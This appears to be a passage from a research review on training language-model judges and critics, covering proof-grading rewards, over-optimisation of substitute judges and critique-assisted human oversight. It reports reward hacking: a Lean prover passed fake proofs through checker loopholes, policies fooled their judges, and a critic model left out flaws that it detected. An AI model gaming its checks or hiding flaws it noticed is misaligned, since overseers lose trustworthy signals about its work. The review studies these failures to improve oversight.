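As a result, the reward doesn't encourage the judge to list every error. On a proof with two fatal errors, the judge earns the full reward by reporting one of them and giving a score of 0. Reporting a second error can't raise the reward, and it halves the reward if that error is invented. The judge may therefore learn to report only the errors it is sure of, whereas RM-NLHF's early reward encouraged padding. An incomplete list would be less helpful to someone who wants to repair the whole proof.

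### Better critiques with equally accurate scores

On held-out proofs, the average rating of the judge's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The steady accuracy is reassuring because a judge could also raise its rating by calling more proofs perfect and reporting no errors.

However, the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the judge was trained to raise them. Some of the increase could come from invented faults that the meta-verifier fails to catch. Shao and colleagues don't report expert ratings of the critiques before and after training, or how often the meta-verifier agrees with experts.

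In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether checking reasons improves verdicts. Experts with doctoral-level training analysed model-written proofs of university mathematics problems and marked the errors in each. The researchers trained one judge with a reward for the verdict alone and another with a reward that also depended on how well its reasons agreed with the expert's analysis. On 94 held-out proofs, the second judge rejected 72.1 percent of the invalid ones, compared with 67.3 percent for the first. The two accepted about the same share of valid proofs (66.1 and 65.5 percent).

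With so few proofs, that gain could be luck. Adding more expert-annotated proofs and a set of repaired, correct ones to the training data made a larger difference, raising the harmonic mean of the two rates from 69.0 to 79.1. The researchers' reward also relied on analyses written by experts, so the result is better evidence for rewarding reasons in general than for DeepSeek's way of doing so.

### Rating a critique instead of writing one

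Rating a critique by whether its reported errors are real can give the judge credit for an error that the human overlooked, which rewarding similarity to a human-written critique does not. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because its argument is circular, and the judge also gives it 0 but points to a division by zero in another step. The expert can check that step, find that the judge is right, and give the critique full marks.

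Human mistakes also do less damage. If a judge reported the three bugs that a HelpSteer3 annotator wrongly saw in the JavaScript program, a rater who checked the code would reject them.

A judge can still get no reward for finding a real error if the original score is wrong. Suppose the expert missed the division by zero and scored the proof 1. A judge that finds the error and answers 0 gets an R_score of 0, so its total reward is 0 no matter how good its critique is.

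Ratings also have weaknesses. A rater may accept a ready-made objection because it sounds plausible. A rating also doesn't identify what the critique left out, whereas a human-written critique can. The two kinds of supervision therefore catch different mistakes, and a trainer with enough money could use both.

Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and that models learn checking from fewer examples. Both claims are plausible, but the paper gives no timings or learning curves to support them.

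### Training a proof writer with the judge

The judge next supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. When this writer had to produce a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the judge easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded both the proof and the self-assessment:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z), where R_Z = R_score × R_meta.

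R_Y is the judge's score for the proof. R_score compares the writer's own score with the judge's, and R_meta now rates the writer's account of its faults. Correctly formatted outputs earn:

| Judge's score for the proof | Writer's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No faults, score 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | The real fault, score 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | No faults, score 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | The real fatal error, score 0 | 0.24 |
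| 0 | No faults, score 1 | 0 |

The writer gets some reward for admitting that its proof fails, but much more for repairing it. It can also use its self-assessment to revise a proof over several attempts. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the average proof score rose as the researchers allowed more attempts.

This reward doesn't use human scores. If the judge misses a fatal error and gives the proof a score of 1, the writer gets full marks both for the faulty proof and for calling it correct.

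### Labels from repeated grading

As the writer improved, its errors became harder to spot and experts needed longer to score its proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced some of this work with an automatic procedure:

1. The judge grades the same proof n times.
2. For each grading that reports faults, the model checks m times whether they are real, and the majority decides.
3. The researchers take the gradings with the lowest score. If at least k of them pass the check, the proof gets that score as its label.
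4. If no grading reports a fault that passes the check, the label is 1.
5. They discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

This procedure supplied all the new labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no numbers.

Running the judge repeatedly works well for flaws that it sometimes finds. If each run has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw, the chance that 64 independent runs all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1 percent. If each run has a 1 percent chance, the chance that all 64 miss it is 53 percent. More runs don't help if the judge can't recognise the flaw.

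If no run finds a proof's flaw, the proof gets a label of 1. The judge then trains on that label and loses reward if it reports the flaw, while the writer can earn full marks for similar proofs. The judge could therefore get worse at finding such flaws from one round to the next. Proofs with flaws that only a few runs find may also drop out of the training data, because step 3 needs k confirmed gradings.

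Other experiments suggest that such blind spots are common. Kong and colleagues accept a proof only if their judge approves it in all eight of its runs. This rule raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0 to 85.0 percent and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4 to 79.4 percent. The remaining 15 percent of invalid proofs passed all eight runs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which requiring unanimity improves precision and a majority vote improves recall.

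Varying the judge's instructions may help more than running it repeatedly with the same ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) reports that judges commonly accept bad proofs by repeating the flawed step and approving it, or by silently supplying the missing argument. The researchers searched for instructions that would expose the errors in 140 incorrect olympiad proofs. One of the strictest caught 108 of the proofs, while a set of 12 together caught all but three.

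One instruction in the set makes use of the second failure by having the judge repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. The result somewhat overstates the judge's performance, because the researchers tuned the instructions on the same 140 proofs. Instructions designed to find errors also led the judge to reject many correct proofs, so the researchers had to combine them differently for general use.

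### Competition results and the state of proof judges

When DeepSeekMath-V2 came out in November 2025, its results were among the best for any model. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and got partial credit on a fifth. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

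These results took a lot of computing. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 gradings. Human experts scored the final proofs, so the results don't rely on the model's own grading.

Other models have since overtaken it. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned all 42 points at the IMO in July 2026.

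Judging proofs has remained difficult, as Kong and colleagues found when they tested leading models of mid-2026 on 888 proofs. The last column of this table counts a rejection only if the judge's reasons also agreed with the expert's analysis:

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Rejected for the right reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
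| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with inadequate reasons, so this is still a problem in strong models. A few of those reasons may have been valid points that the expert missed. The test is also harder than everyday grading, because the researchers selected proofs on which an automatic judge had given inconsistent verdicts. OpenAI and other companies have since released stronger models.

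Across 11 models, those that wrote better proofs also tended to be better at rejecting invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78), but proof-writing skill was only weakly correlated with overall judging performance (0.21). GPT-5.5, the best proof writer in the test, often rejected valid proofs over harmless omissions or choices of notation.

A smaller test from October 2026 also found a gap between models and experts. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions to grade from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements most. Two experts reached 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without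 these aids, which DeepSeek's judge also has to work without.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) checks whether the errors a judge reports in research papers are real by comparing their locations with the places that authors later corrected. This method needs no new human ratings, but a judge can name the right theorem and still misidentify what is wrong with it.

### Machine-checked proofs

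For some proofs, software can now replace the judge. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, so nobody has to decide whether reported errors are real. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results from an internal model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs.

Fewer than half of the 722 papers in the release had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post on how to interpret such code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. Papers without Lean code still depend on human readers or language-model judges to find mistakes.

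With Lean, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. For example, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows the variables to be zero is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

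Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof, although some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. For example, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library.

A model can also learn to cheat a formal checker that supplies its training reward. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that its model, which writes Lean proofs, exploited loopholes in the checks to produce fake proofs that passed. The cheating largely stopped after the team added a stricter inspection of the code and resumed training from an earlier step.

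## Occasional expert comments while a model trains against a substitute judge

DeepSeek's experts needed more and more time per proof as the proof-writing model improved. Creative writing and research planning have the same problem, and they have no automatic checker like Lean to replace the experts. An expert may give excellent feedback on such tasks, but only on a small share of what a model writes during training.

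In May 2026, researchers tested a way to train a model with less of that feedback. They trained the model against a cheaper substitute judge and occasionally asked an expert for written comments on the model's latest outputs, which they used to correct the substitute. The experts in these tests were stronger language models, not people. The best versions matched a model trained directly on the expert's grades while using 3 to 10 times fewer expert assessments.

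### Over-optimisation of a substitute judge

Training against an imperfect judge usually helps at first. After a while, the judge's scores keep rising but the real quality of the outputs falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Suppose a model writes plain, vivid and overwrought stories. The substitute judge gives them 50, 70 and 90 points. The expert agrees about the plain and vivid stories but gives the overwrought ones 20. Training makes high-scoring stories more common:

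| Stage of training | Plain | Vivid | Overwrought | Substitute's average | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 18% | 2% | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Middle | 20% | 70% | 10% | 68.0 | 61.0 |
| End | 0% | 30% | 70% | 84.0 | 35.0 |

At the start, the substitute judge is wrong about only one story in fifty, so a test on these stories would show almost perfect agreement with the expert. The mistake becomes serious only because training leads the model to write mostly stories that the substitute overrates.

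Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimised against the smaller ones. When they picked the best of many sampled answers, the large model's score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score rises to 1 at d = 2 and is back to 0 at d = 4.

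More preference data postpones the peak, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so the gain grows by a factor of only about 1.4. Their analysis assumes that people choose the comparisons in advance, without knowing what the trained model will write. Collecting feedback on the model's current outputs avoids that assumption.

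### The training loop

The May 2026 method works in rounds:

1. The expert assesses a first batch of outputs, and the researchers use the assessments to build a substitute judge from a weaker language model.
2. The model trains against the substitute with a method close to GRPO.
3. Training stops when higher scores from the substitute no longer bring higher scores from the expert.
4. The expert comments on a sample of the new outputs.
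5. The researchers revise the substitute, and training continues from where it stopped.

The experiments covered two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read AI alignment research proposals and planned the best first experiment for each that was feasible in about a week, and Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert. In both tasks, the expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100.

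Some versions used the expert's assessments to change only the substitute's prompt. In one, a language model compared the substitute's assessments with the expert's, looked for systematic differences, and wrote new grading instructions. Another put examples of the expert's assessments in the prompt. The remaining versions trained the substitute's weights on the expert's assessments.

The next table shows how much of the gap to a model trained directly on the expert's grades each approach closed, and how much expert work it saved by comparison:

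| Task | What changed in the substitute | Gap closed | Expert assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Prompt | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| Stories | Weights | 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | Weights | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Research plans | Prompt | Up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Research plans | Weights | 100% | 10 times fewer |

A substitute judge greatly reduces the expert's work because reinforcement learning needs so many grades. Each training step on the story task used eight stories on each of eight topics, so training directly on expert grades would take 64 grades per step, or 32,000 over 500 steps. Among the versions that changed the weights, the one that needed the fewest expert assessments used 3,000 at the start and another 1,500 after every 500 steps.

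Even 3,000 critiques would take people 750 hours to write at 15 minutes per story. A much smaller first batch would not have worked, because training the substitute on only a few assessments made it agree with the expert less than before. The researchers found that it needed somewhere between a thousand and ten thousand assessments to start with.

Changing the substitute's prompt avoids this problem but helped much less. On the research plans, the prompt-based versions generally did no better than a substitute with its original prompt, and over-optimisation happened more suddenly than on the stories. Haiku 4.5 was already a fairly good judge, and the researchers suggest that more capable models may gain less from explicit grading advice.

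### Written feedback compared with scores

The story experiments also compared substitutes that learned from different parts of the expert's assessment:

| What the substitute learned from | Stories assessed at the start | Stories added per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, reasoning about the score, and score | 20,000 | 10,000 | Closed the whole gap |
| Critique, reasoning about the score, and score | 3,000 | 1,500 | Closed about 80% |
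| Critique only | 3,000 | 1,500 | Closed about 80% |
| Score only | 20,000 | 10,000 | Over-optimised within 200 steps in every round |

For the critique-only version, the researchers put the expert's critique in the substitute's prompt and had the substitute write its own assessment and score. They removed assessments that mentioned the critique and trained the substitute to produce the rest without the critique in its prompt. This is similar to the self-distillation of Hong and colleagues, except that the copy given the critique writes full assessments instead of supplying probabilities for text the judge has already written.

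The substitute judge trained only on critiques did as well as one that also learned from the scores. This is encouraging for written feedback, because experts often find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to choose between 62 and 66 points.

The poor result for scores alone is harder to interpret, because the score-only substitute was also the only one that wrote nothing before giving a number. It failed quickly despite getting several times as much data, but its weakness could come from the missing critiques, the missing reasoning, or both. A fairer comparison would include a substitute that writes an assessment but learns only from how close its score is to the expert's. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH were both compared with an outcome-reward judge of that kind, and outperformed it by a few points at most.

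### New outputs and the stopping point

A further test supports returning to the expert. The researchers restarted training from the original model with substitutes from different rounds. The first-round substitute, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories, did not close the gap, but the second- and third-round substitutes closed it completely.

All these substitutes agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the original model's. The later substitutes agreed better only on stories the model wrote after several hundred steps of training. They had learned from more assessments, but extra data alone would probably have helped on the early stories too. The benefit seems to come from learning from the kinds of stories the model writes as it trains. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba update MetaRM throughout training for a similar reason.

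Retraining a judge on a policy's outputs can also go wrong. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that the policy influences what the reward model learns next, because it generates the next round's training data. Ordinary training ignores this influence, so the policy can produce poor outputs that the reward model overrates, and retraining on them can reinforce the error. In the paper's small-scale tests, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too limited to represent what people wanted. A weak substitute judge could have the same limitation.

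The choice of when to stop matters as well. To estimate whether another training step will help, the May 2026 researchers use the approximation

change in the expert's average score ≈ η × average of (R × A),

where R is the expert's score for an output, A is the substitute's score minus its average for that group, and η is the size of the training step. Suppose a group contains two vivid and two plain stories from the earlier example. The substitute's scores are 70, 70, 50 and 50, so A is +10, +10, −10 and −10. The expert gives the same scores, and the average of R × A is +100. The step should help.

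If an overwrought story replaces one of the vivid ones, the substitute gives 90, 70, 50 and 50, and A becomes +25, +5, −15 and −15. The expert gives 20, 70, 50 and 50. The average of A times the expert's score is now −162.5, so the step should lower the expert's score.

In practice, the estimate nearly always predicted a gain, even when the expert's scores were falling. This may be because stories can suddenly become incoherent or far too long, which a calculation based on small steps misses. The researchers also tracked the correlation between the two judges' scores within each group. It fell as over-optimisation set in, but the expert's scores sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive.

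Measuring the correlation reliably takes about a thousand expert assessments, nearly as many as the cheapest version collects in a round. The versions that changed the weights used fixed-length rounds of 500 or 800 steps for stories and 250 for research plans, though the researchers cut some runs short when training became unstable. With human experts, a trainer would have to either pay for frequent checks or guess a safe round length from earlier runs.

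The researchers ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data could differ noticeably. They also acknowledge that a language model is a simplified stand-in for a human expert. Opus 4.1 graded every story under the same instructions to value coherence and dislike clichés and explicit philosophising. Several human editors would disagree about these preferences, and the substitute judge would have to learn from their conflicting comments.

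### Accurate judges and useful rewards

All the methods so far are meant to make a judge agree more closely with people, but several studies have found only a weak connection between closer agreement and better rewards.

A judge's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers, but training also depends on how far apart it scores them. Suppose four answers deserve 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. One judge gives them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, which is a perfect ranking. Another gives them 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, so it gets one of the six pairs wrong. The first judge's scores have 1/400 of the variance of the second's. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low variance slows training, because the minimum training time grows as the inverse cube root of the variance. By that measure, the minimum is about seven times as long for the judge with the perfect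 ranking.

Standard GRPO reduces this problem because dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges small differences. It doesn't help with exact ties, though, and judges that check answers against a list of criteria produce many of them.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies such judges on medical and scientific questions. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets. With five equally weighted criteria and a true-or-false verdict on each, only six rewards are possible. If the judge instead rates each criterion from 0 to 10, there are 51. In one of the paper's examples, six of eight answers get 0.8 and the others get 0.6 and 0, so 15 of the 28 possible pairs are ties.

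Ratings reduced the number of ties in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and led to better policies in 10 of 16 tests. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings gave better results in seven of eight tests, by 0.005 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave better results in only three of eight tests with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B. Finer scores probably help only if the judge can distinguish between adjacent scores, such as 6 and 7.

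GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts but usually produced better policies. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that better judgments aren't always more useful. However, the two accuracy figures don't measure the same thing, because a rating that is one point off still counts as 90 percent right, while a wrong verdict gets no partial credit.

Ties don't fully explain the results either. When GPT-OSS-20B gave verdicts without writing critiques, 38.8 percent of one policy's groups on medical questions had no differences in reward, compared with 6.2 percent when the judge wrote critiques first. Yet the policies scored almost the same on the medical benchmark HealthBench, at 0.262 and 0.261. On science questions, having the weaker judge check all criteria at once raised the share of such groups from 2.6 to 33.8 percent, but the policy's score fell only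 from 0.516 to 0.494. These shares come from the first 80 steps of a single run.

The same experiments compared judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Putting the critique after the verdict gave the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict. That may explain why judges that wrote the critique first did worse. A critique written after the verdict can't influence it, so the lead over judges that wrote no critique must come from the different instructions or from chance. None of these judges had trained on human comments, and such training might make their critiques a better basis for a verdict.

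*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more extreme case. An 8-billion-parameter judge was very accurate on a fixed test but gave almost the same reward to every answer in the groups the researchers examined. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge separated the answers better and produced a stronger policy. The researchers looked at only eight groups per judge, but their recommendation to choose judges by the policies they produce makes sense.

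### Errors that slow training and errors that help

Some of a judge's mistakes do no harm, and a few help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that often gives mediocre answers and seldom gives excellent ones. Scoring the mediocre answers correctly makes them more common, and the policy can then take a long time to learn to give excellent ones. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answers low can speed this up. The proof covers a simplified policy, but an experiment with a real model shows a similar effect. When Qwen3-1.7B had to follow two instructions, one much easier for it than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both.

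That result limits what a trainer can conclude from Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Partial credit breaks ties between answers, but it can also give half-finished answers too much reward. Which effect is larger depends on what the policy can already do.

Shang and colleagues also trained four small language models with 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Measures of accuracy that ignored harmless errors usually predicted improvement better, but their correlation with it did not exceed 0.4 either.

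A judge's accuracy on a fixed test also doesn't establish how it will perform once the policy has changed. Researchers can check this directly on questions with known answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tests a judge whose reward is its estimated probability that an answer is correct. On the policy's answers during training, the judge's probabilities were off by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built from the same model. Its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. But the better reward only partly led to a better policy, because in some groups neither judge gave a usable signal.

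### Reasoning judges and the limits of a model as expert

Stories and open-ended advice have no answer key. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, therefore used a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the reference for both training judges and grading policies. They compared judges that reason in writing before they score with judges that give a score immediately. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100:

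| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference's scores for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the reference | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained only on the reference's scores | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, first trained to imitate the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

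Agreement poorly predicted whether training against a judge would lead to over-optimisation. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to over-optimisation, while a much smaller judge with lower agreement did not. The two 4B judges differed by less than one point in agreement, yet only one led to over-optimisation. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

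The last two rows also help compare written feedback with scores. Both judges reasoned in writing, so reasoning alone can't explain the difference between them. Learning from the reference's written reasoning evidently made the judge much harder to over-optimise against, at least as measured by the reference.

But that measure was misleading. When Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring outputs, they found that the policies had learned to get higher scores from the judges without giving better answers. The reference model gave these outputs high scores, and so did a different model on a public benchmark. Imitating the reference's reasoning may have made the small judge vulnerable to the same tricks as the reference.

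This weakens the evidence from the May 2026 experiments, where the substitute also learned from a stronger model's written assessments and that same model graded the final stories and plans. Nothing suggests that those policies learned to fool the stronger model, but its scores alone could not rule that out. A stronger test would have people who took no part in the training compare the stories with the original model's.

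## Critiques of answers that people cannot grade themselves

All the methods so far relied at some point on a person, a stronger model or a formal checker that could determine whether an answer was good. Sometimes none of these is available. A model might write a program too long for anyone to read closely, or a report that only a few specialists could assess. One proposal is to have a second model, called a critic, write critiques of such work, so that people can check the faults listed in the critiques instead of grading the whole answer.

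In experiments from 2022 and 2024, critics helped people notice more faults in summaries and code, but did not help them pick the correct one of two difficult programs. Researchers have since trained critics by checking whether a critique leads to a better revised answer. This works well when software or an answer key can check the revision, but people need the least help in those cases.

### Checking one fault instead of a whole answer

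Suppose a model writes a 40-page report on a city's finances for a councillor with no training in accounting. She can't tell whether the report is sound, but a critic points out that the spending shares on page 31 add up to 104 percent. She can confirm that with a calculator in a minute, though she might never have found the error herself.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, argue that confirming a reported bug is easier than finding one, so people with a critic's help could supervise harder tasks than they could alone. The argument has three premises:

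1. The critic can name the fault.
2. The person can confirm that the fault is real.
3. The confirmed faults are enough for a verdict on the whole answer.

Each of them could fail for the city report. The critic might not detect that the forecast leaves out pension costs. If it does, the councillor may not know whether such a forecast should include them. And the slip on page 31 might be a real error that doesn't affect the report's conclusions.

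A verdict is easiest to reach when an answer has to meet every requirement, because one confirmed failure is enough to reject it. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this. A critic proposes the one requirement it predicts the answer will fail, and an outside validator checks only that one. If the answer fails, the critic earns the reward, and otherwise the model that wrote the answer does.

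On eight-sentence biographies, this raised the share of correct facts to 88.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent for a method that checked every fact. It also needed only 76,800 checks, compared with 438,949 for that method. But the validator compared facts with Wikipedia, so nobody had to confirm an unfamiliar objection. A biography also passes whenever the critic challenges the wrong fact.

Many tasks don't have such strict requirements. Nearly every essay or policy report has some fault, so someone has to decide how much the faults matter, which can be as hard as grading the whole piece. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that subjective tasks may have no answer that everyone considers faultless.

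### Model critiques of summaries

To test the idea, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI used summaries that answer a question about a text, such as a description of a story's setting. They trained language models on human examples to write these summaries, predict whether a summary had flaws, and write critiques.

Annotators then looked for flaws in three kinds of summary: one by a model, one that a person wrote honestly, and one that the same person wrote with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Half worked alone, and the others saw eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt or edit. With this help, annotators found about 50 percent more flaws and took only slightly longer.

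| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which annotators found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the summary's author considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The last three rows cover the deliberately misleading summaries. They are the best evidence because the person who planted each flaw knew what it was. Without a known flaw to check against, annotators might have accepted bad objections from the model.

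Annotators with help wrote more invalid critiques, about 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23 without help, because they wrote more critiques overall and the valid share hardly changed. They still missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. The task was fairly easy, taking people up to about ten minutes, and the largest increase was in minor flaws found. The experiment doesn't establish that critiques help with work that people can't grade at all.

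### Flaws that a model detects but does not mention

A critic may have information about a flaw that it leaves out of its critique. To look for this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries, then used two methods to choose between them. In the first, the model picked the summary it considered less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model critiqued each summary, and people picked the one with the less serious confirmed fault.

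The model's direct choice gave better summaries than choosing by critique, and larger models didn't narrow the gap. So the models seemed to detect some problems that their critiques left out, which would be a serious weakness in a critic meant to warn people. But a model can also predict that a summary is flawed from superficial clues, such as the style of a careless annotator, without identifying any particular mistake. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, however, choosing by critique worked better.

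A later OpenAI paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), shows how hard it is to measure what a model has detected. The researchers trained models to predict whether somebody had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10 percent of cases where the largest of these detectors was most confidently wrong, critics still named the bug about 54 percent of the time. A detector's score therefore can't serve as an upper limit on what a critic could report, and the researchers left the measurement question open.

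### CriticGPT and bugs inserted by people

The main purpose of that work was to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 that reviews code. Raters often struggle to judge a critique of code when they don't know what is wrong with the code. McAleese and colleagues avoided this by having contractors create the bugs:

1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into a program written by ChatGPT and describes it as if reporting it in a code review. To keep the bugs difficult, the contractor checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
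2. The contractor ranks three model critiques of the altered program, along with the description from the first step.
3. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and the critic trains against it.

CriticGPT also used a search that tried different critiques and balanced thoroughness against false claims.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63 percent of the time. Sixty percent of the time, they preferred critiques that contractors wrote with CriticGPT to critiques that contractors wrote alone.

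CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and criticized trivial details far more often than people did. When it reviewed a program that should open files only inside one folder, it correctly pointed out that a similarly named folder could get past the check. It then exaggerated several smaller issues, such as the program opening files only for reading. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques removed some of these false or trivial criticisms and still covered the real bugs about as well as CriticGPT alone.

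The researchers also tried the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one annotator had rated flawless. Most of these answers were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. Without critiques, second annotators gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers.

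This is encouraging, because the critic was trained mostly on code. But the 24 percent covers only answers that the critic objected to, so part of the difference may come from the critic picking out worse answers. That would also be useful, but it isn't the same as helping a person judge a given answer. Some reviewers may also have accepted objections that were wrong.

Two less prominent results are more relevant to the oversight argument. When raters compared critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code without a description of a known bug, they often disagreed about which critique was better. Critics trained only on such comparisons did much worse. So the training worked best when someone already knew the bug, which won't be the case for work that nobody can grade.

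The other result comes from a test with difficult competition problems. Contractors saw two programs, one correct and one not, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers had sampled many programs to find wrong ones that looked right, and a single critique of each usually missed the bug. A stronger critic might do better, but the test shows that a critic that is good at listing bugs doesn't necessarily help people reach better verdicts.

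*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), a talk by one of CriticGPT's developers, describes a similar system that OpenAI now uses to review every code change proposed inside the company. More than 80 percent of developers' reactions to its comments were positive. The reviewer works much better when it can read the whole code base rather than only the change. Trębacz warns that developers may rely on it too much and that models may learn to get around its checks. Positive reactions can't measure either problem, because developers don't react to bugs that the reviewer missed.

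### Confirming an objection that may be false

People checking an objection may accept a flaw that isn't real, whereas people looking for flaws may miss real ones. Accepting false objections becomes a bigger problem when serious flaws are rare.

A hypothetical critic reports a real flaw in 80 percent of bad answers and a false one in 30 percent of good answers. A person accepts 90 percent of the real reports and 20 percent of the false ones. If 10 percent of the answers are bad, the person rejects 7.2 percent of all answers for real flaws and 5.4 percent for false ones. If the answering model improves and only 2 percent are bad, these figures become 1.4 and 5.9 percent. About four out of five rejections are then mistakes, although neither the critic nor the person has become worse.

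Rewarding the critic for every accepted report would make the problem worse. The critic would get the same reward for a persuasive false report as for a true one, and because most answers are good, it would have more chances to make false reports.

People's own checking may not protect them from wrong answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged a system's answers after being told that it was usually but not always right. The simple forms of help the researchers tested gave no overall advantage. Arguments for both possible answers improved people's accuracy when the system was wrong, but may have reduced it when the system was right, since there was no overall gain. In the second study, people did their own research online and became more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones.

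The same researchers reanalysed data from earlier work that had reported more optimistic results. They found that some of the earlier success probably came from people knowing things that the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### Weak critics and strong learners

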